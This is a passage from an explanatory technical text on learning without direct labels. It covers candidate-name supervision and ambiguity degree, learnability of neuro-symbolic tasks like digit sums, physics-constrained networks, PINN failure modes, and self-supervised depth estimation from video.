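where ψ(u) = max(0, 1 − u)² penalizes any u below 1. This pushes the average score of the candidates up and the score of every other name down. Suppose a face has the candidates Jack and Kate, with scores of 2 and −1. Their average is 0.5, so the first term is only 0.25. An older objective, which Cour and colleagues call naive, pushes up each candidate's score separately. Its penalty here is (0 + 4)/2 = 2, and training would reduce it by raising Kate's score, even if the face is Jack's.

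Nothing in this one scene favors Jack over Kate. But if a similar face appears in a scene with Jack and Hurley, Kate is not a candidate for it, and training lowers her score for faces like this one. The scene with Kate also lowers Hurley's score. Cour and colleagues prove that the classifier names a face correctly if the face and some similar faces of the same person have small enough losses, and if no wrong name is a candidate for all of them.

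The table gives the percentage of faces in *Lost* that each method named incorrectly, measured against hand labels for eight episodes.

| Method | 8 characters | 16 characters | 32 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive objective | 14 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Average over candidates | 10 | 14 | 17 |
| Average over candidates, with extra cues | 6 | 11 | 13 |

With 16 characters, guessing at random among each face's candidate names gave an error of 53%. The extra cues mostly narrowed the candidate sets. If a face's lips move during one of Jack's lines, the face is probably Jack's, and if they stay still, it probably isn't. Another cue came from a gender classifier trained on labeled faces. The test was also easier than naming new faces, because the naming classifier had trained on the same faces and chose only among the candidates for each face.

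Cour and colleagues ran more controlled tests on news photos of ten people, adding wrong names at random instead of taking them from captions. They added two wrong names to the correct one for 95% of the training faces and left the other 5% with only the correct name. The resulting classifier did about as well on new photos as one trained on only 60% of the faces, each labeled with just the correct name.

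### The ambiguity degree

The number of candidates matters less than which names occur together. In another test on the news photos, each face had exactly one wrong candidate, and errors rose as the same wrong name accompanied the right one more often. Cour and colleagues measure this with the *ambiguity degree*

ε = the greatest value of P(z is a candidate | face x, true name y)

taken over all faces x, their true names y and all wrong names z. If the one wrong candidate is equally likely to be any of 15 other characters, ε is 1/15. If Kate is a candidate for half of Jack's faces, ε is at least 0.5.

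Let E be the classifier's true error rate, which nobody can measure without labels, and let O be the rate at which it predicts a name outside the candidate set, which anyone can measure. A correct prediction never falls outside the set. A wrong prediction is among the candidates with probability at most ε, so it falls outside with probability at least 1 − ε. Therefore

(1 − ε)E ≤ O ≤ E

and dividing by 1 − ε gives

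E ≤ O / (1 − ε)

When ε = 0.5, the true error is at most twice the observable one. If 3% of predictions fall outside the candidate sets, between 3% and 6% are wrong. These rates refer to faces in general, so O must be measured on faces the classifier did not train on. Otherwise, a classifier could memorize a candidate for each face and bring O to zero.

When ε = 1, the bound divides by zero and no longer limits the error. Suppose Ana and Ben always appear together. A classifier that calls Ana "Ben" and Ben "Ana" is wrong about all their faces, but its predictions are always in the candidate set. More scenes with both of them would not help. If one character, say Jack, appears in every scene, naming every face "Jack" is also a trivial solution with an O of zero.

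Since ε is a worst case, one inseparable pair is enough to make the bound useless for everyone. Cour and colleagues therefore set aside a fraction δ of the faces, which changes the bound to O/(1 − ε) + δ, where ε now covers only the remaining faces. They also prove a separate bound for each person. In *Lost*, the classifier with 16 characters got 92% of Jack's faces right, but only 33% of Liam Pace's. It confused Liam with his brother Charlie, who often shares scenes with him. It never recognized Ethan Rom, whom it confused with Claire Littleton. Ethan was a candidate in only 0.7% of the sets, so a shortage of examples probably contributed.

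### Wrong predictors that match every signal

An ambiguity degree below 1 is sufficient for learning but not necessary. Liu and Dietterich (2014), in *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem*, point out that Ben's name may accompany every picture of Ana without doing harm, provided that no classifier in the chosen class would ever call Ana "Ben". They replace ε with a ratio that takes the class into account:

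η = the smallest value of O/E over all classifiers in the class that make errors

If η is above zero and the class is not too flexible, a learner that minimizes O will find an accurate classifier given enough data. If some classifier in the class makes errors but has an O of zero, the learner can fail no matter how much data it has. Neither condition covers the narrow case where every wrong classifier has an O above zero but the ratios come arbitrarily close to zero.

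The faces in one photo share a caption, so their candidate sets are not independent. Liu and Dietterich therefore assume that a face's appearance depends only on whose it is, not on who else is in the photo. Let α be the smallest share of captions that name one person without another, over all ordered pairs of people, so that Ana without Ben and Ben without Ana both count. With r faces per photo, η is at least α/r. For example, if α is 2% and each photo has two faces, the true error is at most 100 times the observable one. This is a weak guarantee, but α can be estimated from the captions alone. Elworthy tried and failed to find a way to predict a tagger's accuracy from untagged text. Estimating α doesn't predict accuracy either, but it can show in advance that the candidate sets distinguish everyone.

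Candidate sets are one kind of indirect supervision. Roth describes another signal, for a program that turns questions into database queries: whether the database returned the answer the user expected. Wang, Ning and Roth (2020), in *Learnability with Indirect Supervision Signals*, describe such a signal by its *transition*, the probability of each signal given each label, and prove that learning succeeds under three conditions:

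- The classifiers and the possible transitions are not too flexible for the amount of data.
- The right classifier predicts the signals at least as well as any other.
- Every wrong classifier predicts the signals worse, by at least a fixed multiple of its error rate.

The last condition plays the same role as Liu and Dietterich's requirement that η be above zero. To check the second and third conditions, Wang, Ning and Roth test whether the distribution of signals under the true label differs from the distribution under any wrong label by some minimum Kullback–Leibler divergence. Without this property, which they call *separation*, learning can be arbitrarily hard.

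A signal can separate the labels even if it has fewer values than there are labels. Suppose a light flashes for 10% of the examples in class A, 50% in class B and 90% in class C. A single flash reveals little about an example's class. But if the classifier has to treat similar examples alike, the share of flashes among them reveals their class. The smallest divergence between two of these classes is 0.37, using natural logarithms.

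This works only if the learner knows the transition. If any transition is possible, a classifier that swaps A and C predicts the flashes just as well by assuming that A has the 90% rate. Two annotators with unknown error rates leave the same ambiguity as the voting rules in data programming. Wang, Ning and Roth show that knowing the first annotator is better by some minimum margin is enough, because reversing every label would turn error rates of 10% and 30% into 90% and 70%, making the first annotator worse than the second.

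### Sums of digits and exclusive-or of bits

A signal can also depend on several labels at once. Suppose the training data are pairs of handwritten digits, each labeled only with the sum of its digits. Most sums don't determine the individual digits. A sum of 8, for example, fits nine ordered pairs, from (0, 8) to (8, 0).

Yet no consistent relabeling fits all the sums. Let φ(a) be the digit that a classifier reads whenever the true digit is a. Some pairs contain the same digit twice, and for these the sum requires

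φ(a) + φ(a) = 2a

so φ(a) = a for every digit. Two images with a sum of 6 could be a 2 and a 4, but if both are 3s, and the classifier reads all 3s alike, it has to read them as 3.

Suppose each image shows a bit, 0 or 1, and the signal for a pair of images is the *exclusive-or* of their bits, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout doesn't change which pairs match, so a classifier can mislabel every image and still predict every signal correctly. A label for a single image would be enough to determine which bit is which.

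He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, turn this into a general test. They assume that the classifier gives all images of one digit the same label and different digits different labels, as pretraining on unlabeled images might encourage. Training then only has to determine which label goes with which digit, and each training signal restricts the possible assignments. They prove that the task is learnable exactly when only one assignment satisfies all the restrictions. The table counts the assignments that remain under each of several signals when every pair of digits occurs in the data.

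| Known about each pair | Assignments left | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 1 | Nothing |
| Remainder of the sum after division by 9 | 2 | 0 and 9 can swap |
| Last digit of the sum | 2 | Every digit can move by 5 |
| Remainder after division by 4 | 144 | Digits that differ by 4 or 8 can trade places |
| Remainder after division by 3 | 864 | Digits that differ by 3, 6 or 9 can trade places |
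| Remainders after division by 3 and by 4 | 1 | Nothing |
| Exclusive-or of two bits | 2 | 0 and 1 can swap |

The last digit of the sum is less informative than the sum itself, because moving both digits by 5 changes the sum by 0, 10 or −10, which leaves its last digit the same. The remainders after division by 3 and by 4 each leave hundreds of possible assignments, but together they determine each digit's remainder after division by 12, which is different for every digit. He and Li trained a network on both signals, and it learned the digits, which it could not learn from either signal alone. Remainders for 2 and 3 were not enough, because 0 and 6, for example, can still be swapped.

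When several assignments remain, He and Li bound the average error by the share of digits on which the assignments disagree. For remainders after division by 9, the assignments disagree only on 0 and 9, so the bound is 2/10.

These results depend on which pairs are in the data. Takemura and colleagues use a benchmark with the digits 0 to 4 and only four kinds of pair: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two identify 0 and 1. The other two allow three readings of the digits 2, 3 and 4: as 2, 3 and 4, as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. Only the first reading gives every digit a different label, so identifying all five digits also requires a rule that no two digits share a label.

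Checking for a unique assignment is easy with ten digits but can be hard in general. Takemura and colleagues prove that the problem is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm solves all large cases quickly. They use a logic solver to search for a second valid assignment. If one exists, a few labels can resolve the ambiguity, and two are enough for their earlier example with four outputs.

### How much data the signals require

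Even if only the right classifier matches every signal, a finite dataset may not contain enough examples to rule out the others. For candidate names, Liu and Dietterich prove that the number of examples that is enough to guarantee a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to

1 / ln(2/(1 + ε))

This is 2.4 times as many examples as with ordinary labels, where ε is zero, when ε is 0.5, about 14 times as many when it is 0.9, and 138 times as many when it is 0.99. In practice, near-inseparable pairs are therefore almost as bad as inseparable ones.

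With functions of several labels, the amount depends on how often a wrong classifier gets the signal wrong. *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2023) analyzes this without assuming that the classifier reads all images of a digit the same way. Suppose it misreads a fraction R of the images, and the two images in each pair are drawn independently. It misreads exactly one of them with probability 2R(1 − R), which always makes the predicted sum wrong. A classifier that misreads 10% of images therefore gets at least 18% of the sums wrong, so its errors are easy to detect.

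When R is close to 1, most pairs contain two errors, which can cancel. For example, reading a 3 and a 5 as two 4s leaves the sum at 8. But two errors of the same kind, such as reading two 3s as two 4s, can't cancel. Each of the ten digits has nine wrong readings, so there are 90 kinds of error, and the chance that a pair contains the same kind twice is at least R²/90. So even a classifier that misreads every image gets at least 1.1% of the sums wrong.

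Exclusive-or has only the first of these safeguards. The predicted signal is wrong with probability exactly 2R(1 − R), which is 18% when R is 10% and zero when R is 100%. Training can push the classifier toward reading all the bits correctly or all of them backward, because both fit the signals equally well.

For products of digits, the situation is reversed. One error can go unnoticed, because 0 × 1 and 0 × 2 are both 0, so only the R²/90 argument always applies. A classifier that misreads 10% of images might get as few as one product in 9,000 wrong. *Neuro-symbolic Weak Supervision* (2025) uses these results to compare the two operations. To guarantee an error below t, addition needs a number of examples proportional to 1/t, leaving out logarithmic factors. For products of M digits from c classes, the guarantee requires a number proportional to

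c^(2M−2) / t^M

With pairs of ten digits and a target error of 1%, the two expressions equal 100 and 1,000,000. This is a worst case over all possible distributions of digits, and He and Li's networks learned from products without difficulty.

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth also prove that a known function of several labels guarantees learning, whatever the distribution of the data, if and only if applying it to copies of a single label gives a different result for each label. Adding two digits meets this condition, because a + a is different for every digit a, but exclusive-or does not, because 0 and 0 give the same result as 1 and 1. The condition is necessary because a dataset might contain only one class. If every image showed a 0, for instance, a model that read them all as 1s would still match every exclusive-or result.

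He and Li's assumption makes the data requirement much smaller. If κ is the probability of the rarest combination of labels and B the number of combinations, they need

N > (1/κ) × ln(B/t)

examples, which is roughly enough to see every combination at least once. With 100 equally likely pairs of digits and t = 0.01, this is about 920 pairs. Most of the work has then already gone into sorting the images by digit, and the sums only have to name the groups.

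### Whether training finds the answer

The theorems assume a learner that finds the classifier that gets the fewest signals wrong. Real training methods follow gradients or make guesses, and can end with a different classifier. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth tested several methods on weighted sums of digits, such as 2 times one digit plus 5 times another. The weights were whole numbers from 1 to 5, and the learner had to infer them along with the digits. The table gives the percentage of digits classified correctly after training on pairs, with no labeled images.

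| Training method | Weighted sums | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NeurASP | 4,000 | 98 |
| NeuroLog | 4,000 | 97 |
| DeepProbLog | 4,000 | 96 |
| ENT | 10,000 | 40 |
| Abductive learning | 10,000 | 9 |

Three methods read nearly every digit correctly, so the signals contained enough information, but abductive learning did no better than chance even with more data. NeuroLog and DeepProbLog add up the probabilities of all the digit combinations that give the right sum, as the semantic loss does. Abductive learning instead picks the most plausible combination and trains on it as though it were correct. If the early guesses are mostly wrong, training can reinforce them, as happened with the transliteration system that had no rules.

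Longer sums made the starting point more important. With three digits per sum, NeuroLog reached 61% accuracy without labels and 97% after pretraining on 16 labeled images. A version of another system, Scallop, that considered only the most probable combination improved from 21% to 97%. Pretraining alone gave only 58%, so the labels mainly helped by starting training close enough to the right answer for the classifier to learn the rest from the sums. With four digits per sum, the best result was 78%, even with the 16 labels and 10,000 sums. Most of the difficulty came from the unknown weights. When Wang, Tsamoura and Roth supplied them, accuracy exceeded 98% even with ten digits per sum.

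Some runs can succeed even when the guarantee does not hold. *Neuro-symbolic Weak Supervision* also considers an operation that does not satisfy the general condition. With the same signals, its results fell into two separate groups depending on the random seed, with some runs succeeding and others failing.

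## Tracking objects from the laws of motion

A law of motion restricts the outputs for every frame of a video at once, while the sum of two digits restricts two labels. Stewart and Ermon used two laws of motion and one logical rule to train small neural networks on images without labels. They labeled some images by hand, but only to measure the results.

### A thrown pillow

Stewart and Ermon recorded 65 throws of a pillow with a fixed laptop webcam, 602 images in all, and kept 25 throws for testing. Their network takes a single frame and outputs one number, which should be the pillow's height.

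The height of a thrown object traces a parabola, and gravity fixes its curvature. For frame i of a throw, Stewart and Ermon write

yᵢ = y₀ + v₀(iΔt) + a(iΔt)²

where Δt is the 0.1 seconds between frames and a is −9.8 m/s². The starting height y₀ and speed v₀ differ from throw to throw. The loss for five consecutive frames takes three steps:

1. Subtract a(iΔt)² from each of the five outputs.
2. Fit a straight line to the results by least squares.
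3. Add up the distances between the results and the line.

This is the same as fitting a parabola of fixed curvature to the outputs and adding up the distances from it.

A constant output fails this test. After step 1, five equal outputs lie on a curve instead of a line, and the loss is 0.78 whatever the constant. Outputs that rise or fall steadily have the same loss. The loss is lower only if the outputs curve by the right amount. The network sees one frame at a time, with no information about when in the throw it occurred, so it can't produce a parabola by counting frames. It must instead extract a quantity from the picture that traces a parabola as the pillow flies.

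On the test throws, the outputs had a correlation of 90.1% with heights measured by hand, compared with 12.1% for random outputs. The same network trained on labels reached 94.5%, but its task was somewhat easier because the labels were heights in pixels. A network trained on the fixed curvature also has to adjust for distance, because a distant pillow falls fewer pixels per second than a near one.

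The printed equation omits a factor of one half, since an object falls by ½ × 9.8t². Stewart and Ermon's slides, *Constraint based learning*, also give the term as 9.8t². A network that fits the printed equation exactly would output twice the height in meters. The test could not reveal this error because it measured correlation, which does not depend on scale.

### Other quantities that trace a parabola

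Height is not the only quantity in the video that can follow a parabola. If the pillow moves sideways at a constant speed u, its horizontal position is x₀ + ut, and the square of this is

x₀² + 2x₀ut + u²t²

At 2 meters per second, the last term is 4t², and multiplying the whole expression by −2.45 gives the required −9.8t². If every throw had this speed, a network could output this quantity instead of the height and have zero loss. But for a throw at 3 meters per second, the same output contains −22.05t² instead of the required −9.8t². Including throws at different speeds therefore rules out squared horizontal position as a solution.

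Some wrong outputs also satisfy the physics constraint. Suppose a network outputs the correct value plus k times the horizontal position. Horizontal position changes linearly with time, so the extra term only tilts the line in step 2. The loss stays at zero for every k and every throwing speed. Stewart and Ermon say that training recovers the height "up to an additive constant", but the physics alone doesn't determine k either. The high correlation suggests that k was small in their network. The loss doesn't favor a small k, so the network's inductive bias probably did.

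### A walking man

In the second experiment, the network had to find the horizontal position of a man walking across the picture. Stewart and Ermon assumed that he walked at a constant velocity over short periods, so they removed the gravity term and penalized the distance from a straight line.

Without gravity, the constraint no longer requires any curvature. If the positions y satisfy it, so does λy + C for any numbers λ and C, and setting λ = 0 gives a constant. Stewart and Ermon found that the network always learned this trivial solution unless they added something to prevent it.

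They added two auxiliary terms. One rewards a higher standard deviation among the five outputs, with a weight of 0.6. On its own, it would make the outputs grow without limit, so the other penalizes outputs below 0 or above 10, with a weight of 0.8. If five evenly spaced outputs fill this range, stretching them evenly until the largest reaches 11 raises the standard deviation by about 0.35. This adds about 0.21 to the reward and 0.8 to the penalty, so the outputs stay inside the range. The terms don't determine whether 10 means the left or the right side of the picture.

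The network's outputs had a correlation of 95.4% with the man's true position, while the same network trained on labels scored 80.5%. This is weak evidence that constraints work better than labels, because the dataset had only 11 trajectories, with 507 images, and the supervised network had overfitted, scoring 99.8% on the halves it trained on. Stewart and Ermon expect a well-trained supervised network to score close to 100%.

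The scoring was also generous. Stewart and Ermon chose the scale and offset for each trajectory that best matched the outputs to the true positions. Even random noise averages 45% over five predictions under this rule. If the man walks at a constant velocity, any output that changes steadily with time gets a perfect score, even if the network gets it from a clock on the wall rather than from the man.

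### Peach implies Mario

The third experiment replaced the law of motion with a logical rule about single images. Each image contained up to four video game characters, and Mario was always present when Peach was. The other two, Yoshi and Bowser, appeared at random. One network had to detect Peach, and a second had to detect Mario. The constraint required the second network to detect Mario whenever the first detected Peach.

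Two networks that always answer "yes" satisfy this rule, so Stewart and Ermon added three auxiliary terms:

- The answers should stay the same when the image is flipped horizontally or vertically.
- Each network's answers should vary across a batch of 16 images.
- The pair of networks should use all three permitted combinations of answers about equally often.

The formula for the last term seems to contain a misprint. For each combination v, it penalizes the square of

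Pr(v) − 1/3 + (1/3 − μᵥ)

where Pr(v) is the probability that the networks give to v for one image, and μᵥ is the share of the batch for which v is their most probable answer. The two thirds cancel, so networks that always choose the same combination with certainty would have no penalty. The intended target for Pr(v) was probably 1/3 + (1/3 − μᵥ), which is higher for combinations that the networks rarely choose.

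Even with these terms, the rule leaves an ambiguity like that of exclusive-or. The three kinds of image can be matched to the three permitted pairs of answers in six ways, all of which satisfy the rule. The table shows three of these matchings, with the first network's answer listed first in each pair.

| Characters in the image | Correct answers | Wrong answers found by Stewart and Ermon | Reversed answers |
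|---|---|---|---|
| Peach and Mario | yes, yes | yes, yes | no, no |
| Mario without Peach | no, yes | no, no | no, yes |
| Neither | no, no | no, yes | yes, yes |

Stewart and Ermon changed the architecture to remove the ambiguity they had found. Each network divides the image into a 7-by-7 grid and must base its answer on one cell. If the first network finds something, the second can't use a cell within two spaces of it. In the third column, the second network's answer for an image with Mario depends on whether Peach is there too, and a cell that shows only Mario doesn't show whether Peach is elsewhere in the image.

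The last column is harder to exclude. In it, the first network answers "yes" when Mario is absent, and the second answers "yes" when Peach is absent. This obeys the rule because an image without Mario never contains Peach. Each answer depends on only one character, so one cell is enough. The architecture rules out four of the six ways to match images with answers, leaving this one and the correct one. The constraint and the auxiliary terms do not distinguish between these two, so the choice between them must have come from the networks' inductive bias or from chance.

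The trained networks described all 128 test images correctly. When Stewart and Ermon removed any of the three auxiliary terms, learning failed. The images were simple, and each character changed only slightly from one image to the next.

### Constraints learned from a simulator

The movements of a person's legs have no short formula like that of a parabola. *Learning with Weak Supervision from Physics and Data-Driven Constraints* (Ren, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) describes how to extract a constraint from examples of valid outputs instead. The examples don't have to match any particular image, so they can come from a simulator.

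The method, which *Adversarial Constraint Learning for Structured Prediction* sets out in detail, trains two networks against each other. One network, f, turns images into outputs. The other, a *discriminator* D, learns to give high scores to simulated outputs and low scores to those from f. Training searches for

min over f, max over D: average of D(y) − average of D(f(x))

where y comes from the simulator and x from the video. Because f can improve only by raising its scores, its outputs become harder to distinguish from the simulated ones.

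Ren and colleagues first tracked a pendulum in a YouTube video of 170 frames. It completed a swing about every 12 frames, so they simulated sine waves with a fixed amplitude and periods of 10 to 14 frames. The network again received one frame at a time, while the discriminator received five outputs in a row. Without labels, the network's outputs had a 96.3% correlation with the true position, almost the same as the 96.6% from a handwritten constraint. The fixed amplitude excludes constant outputs, but it doesn't distinguish left from right, because a sine wave turned upside down is still a sine wave.

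The second task was to locate the hips, knees and feet of people doing a jump and side kick. In this movement, the legs roughly form a widening trapezoid, so Ren and colleagues simulated many such trapezoids. They had 28 short sequences for training and 7 for testing. A predicted joint counted as correct if its distance from the true position was at most a tenth of the body's height or width, whichever was larger. The table gives the percentage of correct joints, averaged over the six joints.

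| Labeled sequences | Labels only | Labels and learned constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65.7 |
| 1 | 52.3 | 82.7 |
| 3 | 74.6 | 85.1 |
| 7 | 84.3 | 89.6 |
| 28 | 93.5 | 95.4 |

With no labels, the network found the right shape but put it slightly to one side. The people were not exactly in the center of the picture, and moving all six joints by the same small amount still produced a valid trapezoid. One labeled sequence corrected this shift and raised accuracy by 17 points, to about the level reached with seven labeled sequences and no constraint.

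### When a law of motion identifies the position

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics from Video*, worked out when a law of motion determines what a network extracts from each frame. They study objects whose position z obeys

z″ + γ₁z′ + γ₀z = 0

where z′ is the velocity, z″ is the acceleration, and γ₁ and γ₀ are unknown constants for damping and stiffness. A pendulum with small swings is one example. The network's output is some smooth function f(z) of the position, and training fits a law of the same form to it, with constants η₁ and η₀.

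If both laws hold exactly, substituting one into the other gives, for an object passing position z at velocity v,

f″(z)v² + (η₁ − γ₁)f′(z)v + η₀f(z) − γ₀zf′(z) = 0

For a fixed z, this is a quadratic equation in v. A quadratic with three different solutions must have all coefficients equal to zero. So if the object passes each position in some range at three different velocities, f″ is zero in that range, and the output is the true position up to scale and offset. The fitted constants also equal the true ones. This generalizes the pillow example, where throws at different speeds ruled out squared horizontal position.

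A damped pendulum satisfies the condition in a single video, because it passes each point near the center more slowly each time. If the damping is too strong for it to swing, it passes each point at most twice, so several videos are needed. In a simulation where both constants were 4, Wang and colleagues estimated them as 4.02 and 4.04 from three videos that met the condition, but as 2.35 and 2.76 from three that did not. The condition isn't always necessary in practice, since the constants of an undamped pendulum came out almost exactly right even though it passes each point at only two velocities.

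The theorem assumes that a frame's appearance depends only on z and that the output isn't constant. An output that mixes the pillow's height with its horizontal position violates the first assumption. To enforce the second, Wang and colleagues penalize outputs whose standard deviation falls below 1. Without this penalty, they estimated a stiffness of about zero for a swinging pendulum whose true stiffness was 4.

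The choice of auxiliary term also affects accuracy. An earlier method pushed the outputs toward a normal distribution, which worked for swinging pendulums. For a pendulum with just enough damping to prevent swinging, it gave a stiffness of 9.27 when the correct value was 4, while the penalty on low standard deviations gave 4.02. The normal distribution may be the wrong shape for outputs that settle toward one value.

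On real videos, Wang and colleagues estimated pendulum lengths of 0.50, 0.97 and 1.60 meters, where the true lengths were 0.45, 0.90 and 1.50.

An estimate can also be accurate because of its starting value rather than anything learned from the video. *IRIS* (Khanbayov, Barhdadi et al., 2026) tested the earlier method's program and found that its estimate of gravity was exactly right on some videos. The estimate had started at 9.81 m/s², and a programming error prevented training from changing it. In the same paper's test on a 0.45-meter pendulum, the program's estimate of the length was off by 95 meters, although its developers had reported an estimate of 0.51 meters. Fixing the programming error reduced the difference to 3.8 meters.

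### Networks trained on a differential equation

Stewart and Ermon's slides list the wave equation and the temperature equation as possible constraints for future work. Researchers now use such equations to train *physics-informed neural networks*. These networks take a place and a time as input, instead of an image, and output a physical quantity at that point, such as temperature.

A standard test is the convection equation

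∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

which describes a wave that moves at speed β without changing shape. Many functions satisfy it, including every constant, so the problem also needs an *initial condition*, such as u = sin x at time zero. A *boundary condition* requires the two ends of the interval, x = 0 and x = 2π, to have equal values. The initial condition amounts to a set of labels for time zero, but there are no labels for later times.

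Only u = sin(x − βt) satisfies all these conditions. Along each path x = x₀ + βt, the rate of change of u equals the left side of the equation, which is zero, so u stays constant at its initial value.

It isn't possible to evaluate the equation everywhere, so training uses a sample of places and times called *collocation points*. The loss is the sum of three averages: the squared *residual* (the left side of the equation) at the collocation points, the squared error at time zero, and the squared difference between the two ends.

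Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, found that a physics-informed network solved the convection equation when the coefficient β was small but had an error of almost 100% when β was above 10. They trained each network at least ten times, from different random starting points. The same network could learn the solution for higher β if training began with a small β and increased it gradually, so the architecture was not the limitation. They concluded that the equation made the loss too difficult to minimize.

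*PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* (Andersen and Matsubara, 2026) offers a different explanation. In its experiments with β = 50, the network's output was close to zero over most of the domain. The residual was small at the 400 collocation points but large between some of them, so the network satisfied the sampled constraint without satisfying the equation.

For example, suppose the function is s(t) sin(x − βt), where s starts at 1 and later drops to 0. Its residual is s′(t) sin(x − βt), which is zero whenever s is constant. If the whole drop falls between two consecutive times on the collocation grid, the function has zero loss but is wrong at every time after the drop. It is then zero everywhere, which is a trivial solution of the equation without its initial condition.

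Such an error is easy to detect without knowing the solution. If the drop takes 1% of the total time, the mean squared residual over the whole domain is about 50, so a fresh random sample of points would reveal the error. Andersen and Matsubara used 10,000 random points, and in every failure of this kind, the loss at these points stayed high while the training loss fell.

*On the convergence of PINNs* (Doumèche, Biau and Boyer, 2023) proves that this kind of overfitting is possible in general, using networks whose derivatives grow without limit. It also proves that a penalty on the size of the weights prevents this overfitting if the penalty shrinks slowly enough as the number of points grows. The penalty guarantees that the network satisfies the conditions on average, but not that it converges to the solution. For linear equations, also penalizing the network's derivatives guarantees convergence.

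*On the Role of Fixed Points of Dynamical Systems* (2022) shows that training on other equations can also settle on constant solutions, even unstable ones. For example, a pendulum balanced exactly upright satisfies the law of motion forever, but a real pendulum would soon fall. *Stabilizing PINNs* (2025) adds that the usual random starting weights favor an output of zero.

Researchers disagree about how many of the failures come from overfitting. *FP64 is All You Need* (2025) attributes them to rounding, and proposes storing numbers with 64 bits instead of 32. The 64-bit network solved the wave equation with 10,201 collocation points inside the domain. When Andersen and Matsubara used only 144, it failed, but it succeeded once they penalized the gradient of the residual, which keeps the residual from rising steeply next to a collocation point. The table compares the two methods on four equations,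 both with 64-bit numbers. Errors are relative to the size of the true solution, and the counts include points on the boundaries.

| Equation | Error without penalty | Points | Error with gradient penalty | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convection | 0.59% | 10,403 | 0.0005% | 800 |
| Reaction | 2.7% | 10,403 | 0.0011% | 456 |
| Wave | 0.80% | 10,504 | 0.038% | 444 |
| Allen–Cahn | 1.6% | 10,504 | 0.0096% | 4,396 |

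The gradient penalty applies only at the collocation points, so the wrong function with the sudden drop still has no penalty if s is flat at those points. But a network needs large weights to produce such a sharp drop, and in practice the penalty was enough to keep training from producing it. An ordinary penalty on the squared weights also prevented the failure on the convection equation, even with 32-bit numbers, though it took longer and was less accurate.

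Some failures come from optimization rather than overfitting. On the Allen–Cahn equation, whose solution has sharp boundaries between regions, Andersen and Matsubara's 32-bit network did badly at both the training and test points. The difficulty here was in minimizing the loss, and using 64-bit numbers fixed it. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) treats optimization as the usual cause of failure. In one of its examples, a network starts out symmetric and stays that way throughout training, even though the true solution is not.

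## Estimating depth from unlabeled video

Stewart and Ermon's networks learned from the way objects move past a fixed camera. When the camera itself moves, geometry determines how the view should change, which constrains *depth*, the distance from the camera to whatever a pixel shows. If the predicted depths and camera motion are both right, a program can use them to rebuild one video frame from the colors of the next. Labels for this task usually come from laser scanners, which are expensive and measure depth at only some pixels.

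### Following one pixel

Zhou, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Learning of Depth and Ego-Motion from Video*, trained two networks together. The depth network takes a single frame and predicts the depth of every pixel. The pose network takes several frames and predicts how the camera moved between them. A pixel p in one frame should then match the position p′ in a neighboring frame, where

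p′ ~ K T D(p) K⁻¹ p

The symbols have these meanings:

- p is the pixel's column and row, followed by a 1.
- K is a matrix containing the camera's focal length and image center, which must be known.
- D(p) is the predicted depth.
- T is the predicted camera motion, which converts a point's coordinates from the first camera position to the second.
- The sign ~ means that dividing the right side by its third coordinate gives the column and row of p′.

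Suppose the focal length is 700 pixels, the image center is at column 600 and row 200, and the camera moves 2 meters straight ahead. For a pixel at column 740 and row 270 with a predicted depth of 10 meters, the calculation has four steps:

1. K⁻¹ turns the pixel into a direction: (140/700, 70/700, 1) = (0.2, 0.1, 1).
2. Multiplying by the depth gives a point in space: (2, 1, 10).
3. The camera has moved 2 meters closer, so T changes the point to (2, 1, 8).
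4. K projects it back into the image, at column 600 + 700 × 2/8 = 775 and row 200 + 700 × 1/8 = 287.5.

The program reads the color at this position in the second frame, averaging rows 287 and 288, and compares it with the color of the original pixel. The difference is the *photometric error*, and training adjusts both networks to reduce it.

### What matching images leaves open

If we double both the depth and the camera's movement, the point in step 2 becomes (4, 2, 20) and the point in step 3 becomes (4, 2, 16), which again projects to (775, 287.5). Any other common factor also cancels, so we can't tell a street from a perfect scale model of it using video from one camera.

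One known length removes this ambiguity. *3D Packing for Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2019) gets that length from the vehicle's measured speed. If the car travels at 20 meters per second and the frames are 0.1 seconds apart, the camera moved 2 meters between frames, which sets the scale of the depths.

Depth is harder to estimate on surfaces without texture. If the depth were 20 meters and the movement still 2, the pixel would land near (756, 278) instead. On a brick wall, the color there would probably be wrong, but on a blank white wall both positions are white, so both depths have zero error. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that wrong geometry can produce good images of some scenes, but argue that it can't do so consistently across many different ones.

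Most methods also add a *smoothness* term, an auxiliary term that penalizes changes in depth between neighboring pixels. A common version adds up

|difference in d/d̄| × e^(−|difference in color|)

where d is the inverse of the depth and d̄ is its average over the image. The exponential makes the penalty smaller where the color changes, since the edges of objects often lie there. On a blank wall, the term favors depths between those at the wall's edges. Dividing by d̄ matters because of the free scale. Without it, the networks could cut the penalty to a tenth by making every depth and the camera's movement ten times larger, and the images would match as well as before.

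### Training with two cameras

Godard, Mac Aodha and Brostow (2016), in *Unsupervised Monocular Depth Estimation with Left-Right Consistency*, used pairs of images from two cameras side by side. The distance b between the cameras is known, so the scale is too. An object's position differs between the two images by a number of pixels called the *disparity*, and

depth = b × focal length / disparity

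With cameras 0.5 meters apart and a focal length of 700 pixels, a disparity of 35 pixels corresponds to a depth of 10 meters. The network receives only the left image but predicts disparities for both images, which are used during training to rebuild each image from the other. Because the cameras take both pictures at the same moment, moving objects don't interfere with this reconstruction.

When Godard and colleagues used the image-generation method of an earlier system, Deep3D, the rebuilt images looked plausible but the depths were wrong by 41.2% on average. Adding a smoothness term reduced the error to 15.1%. With their own image-generation method, which also had a smoothness term, the error was 12.4%. They also required the left and right disparities to agree, which made object edges cleaner but hardly changed the average error (12.3% without this requirement).

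### The car that seems infinitely far away

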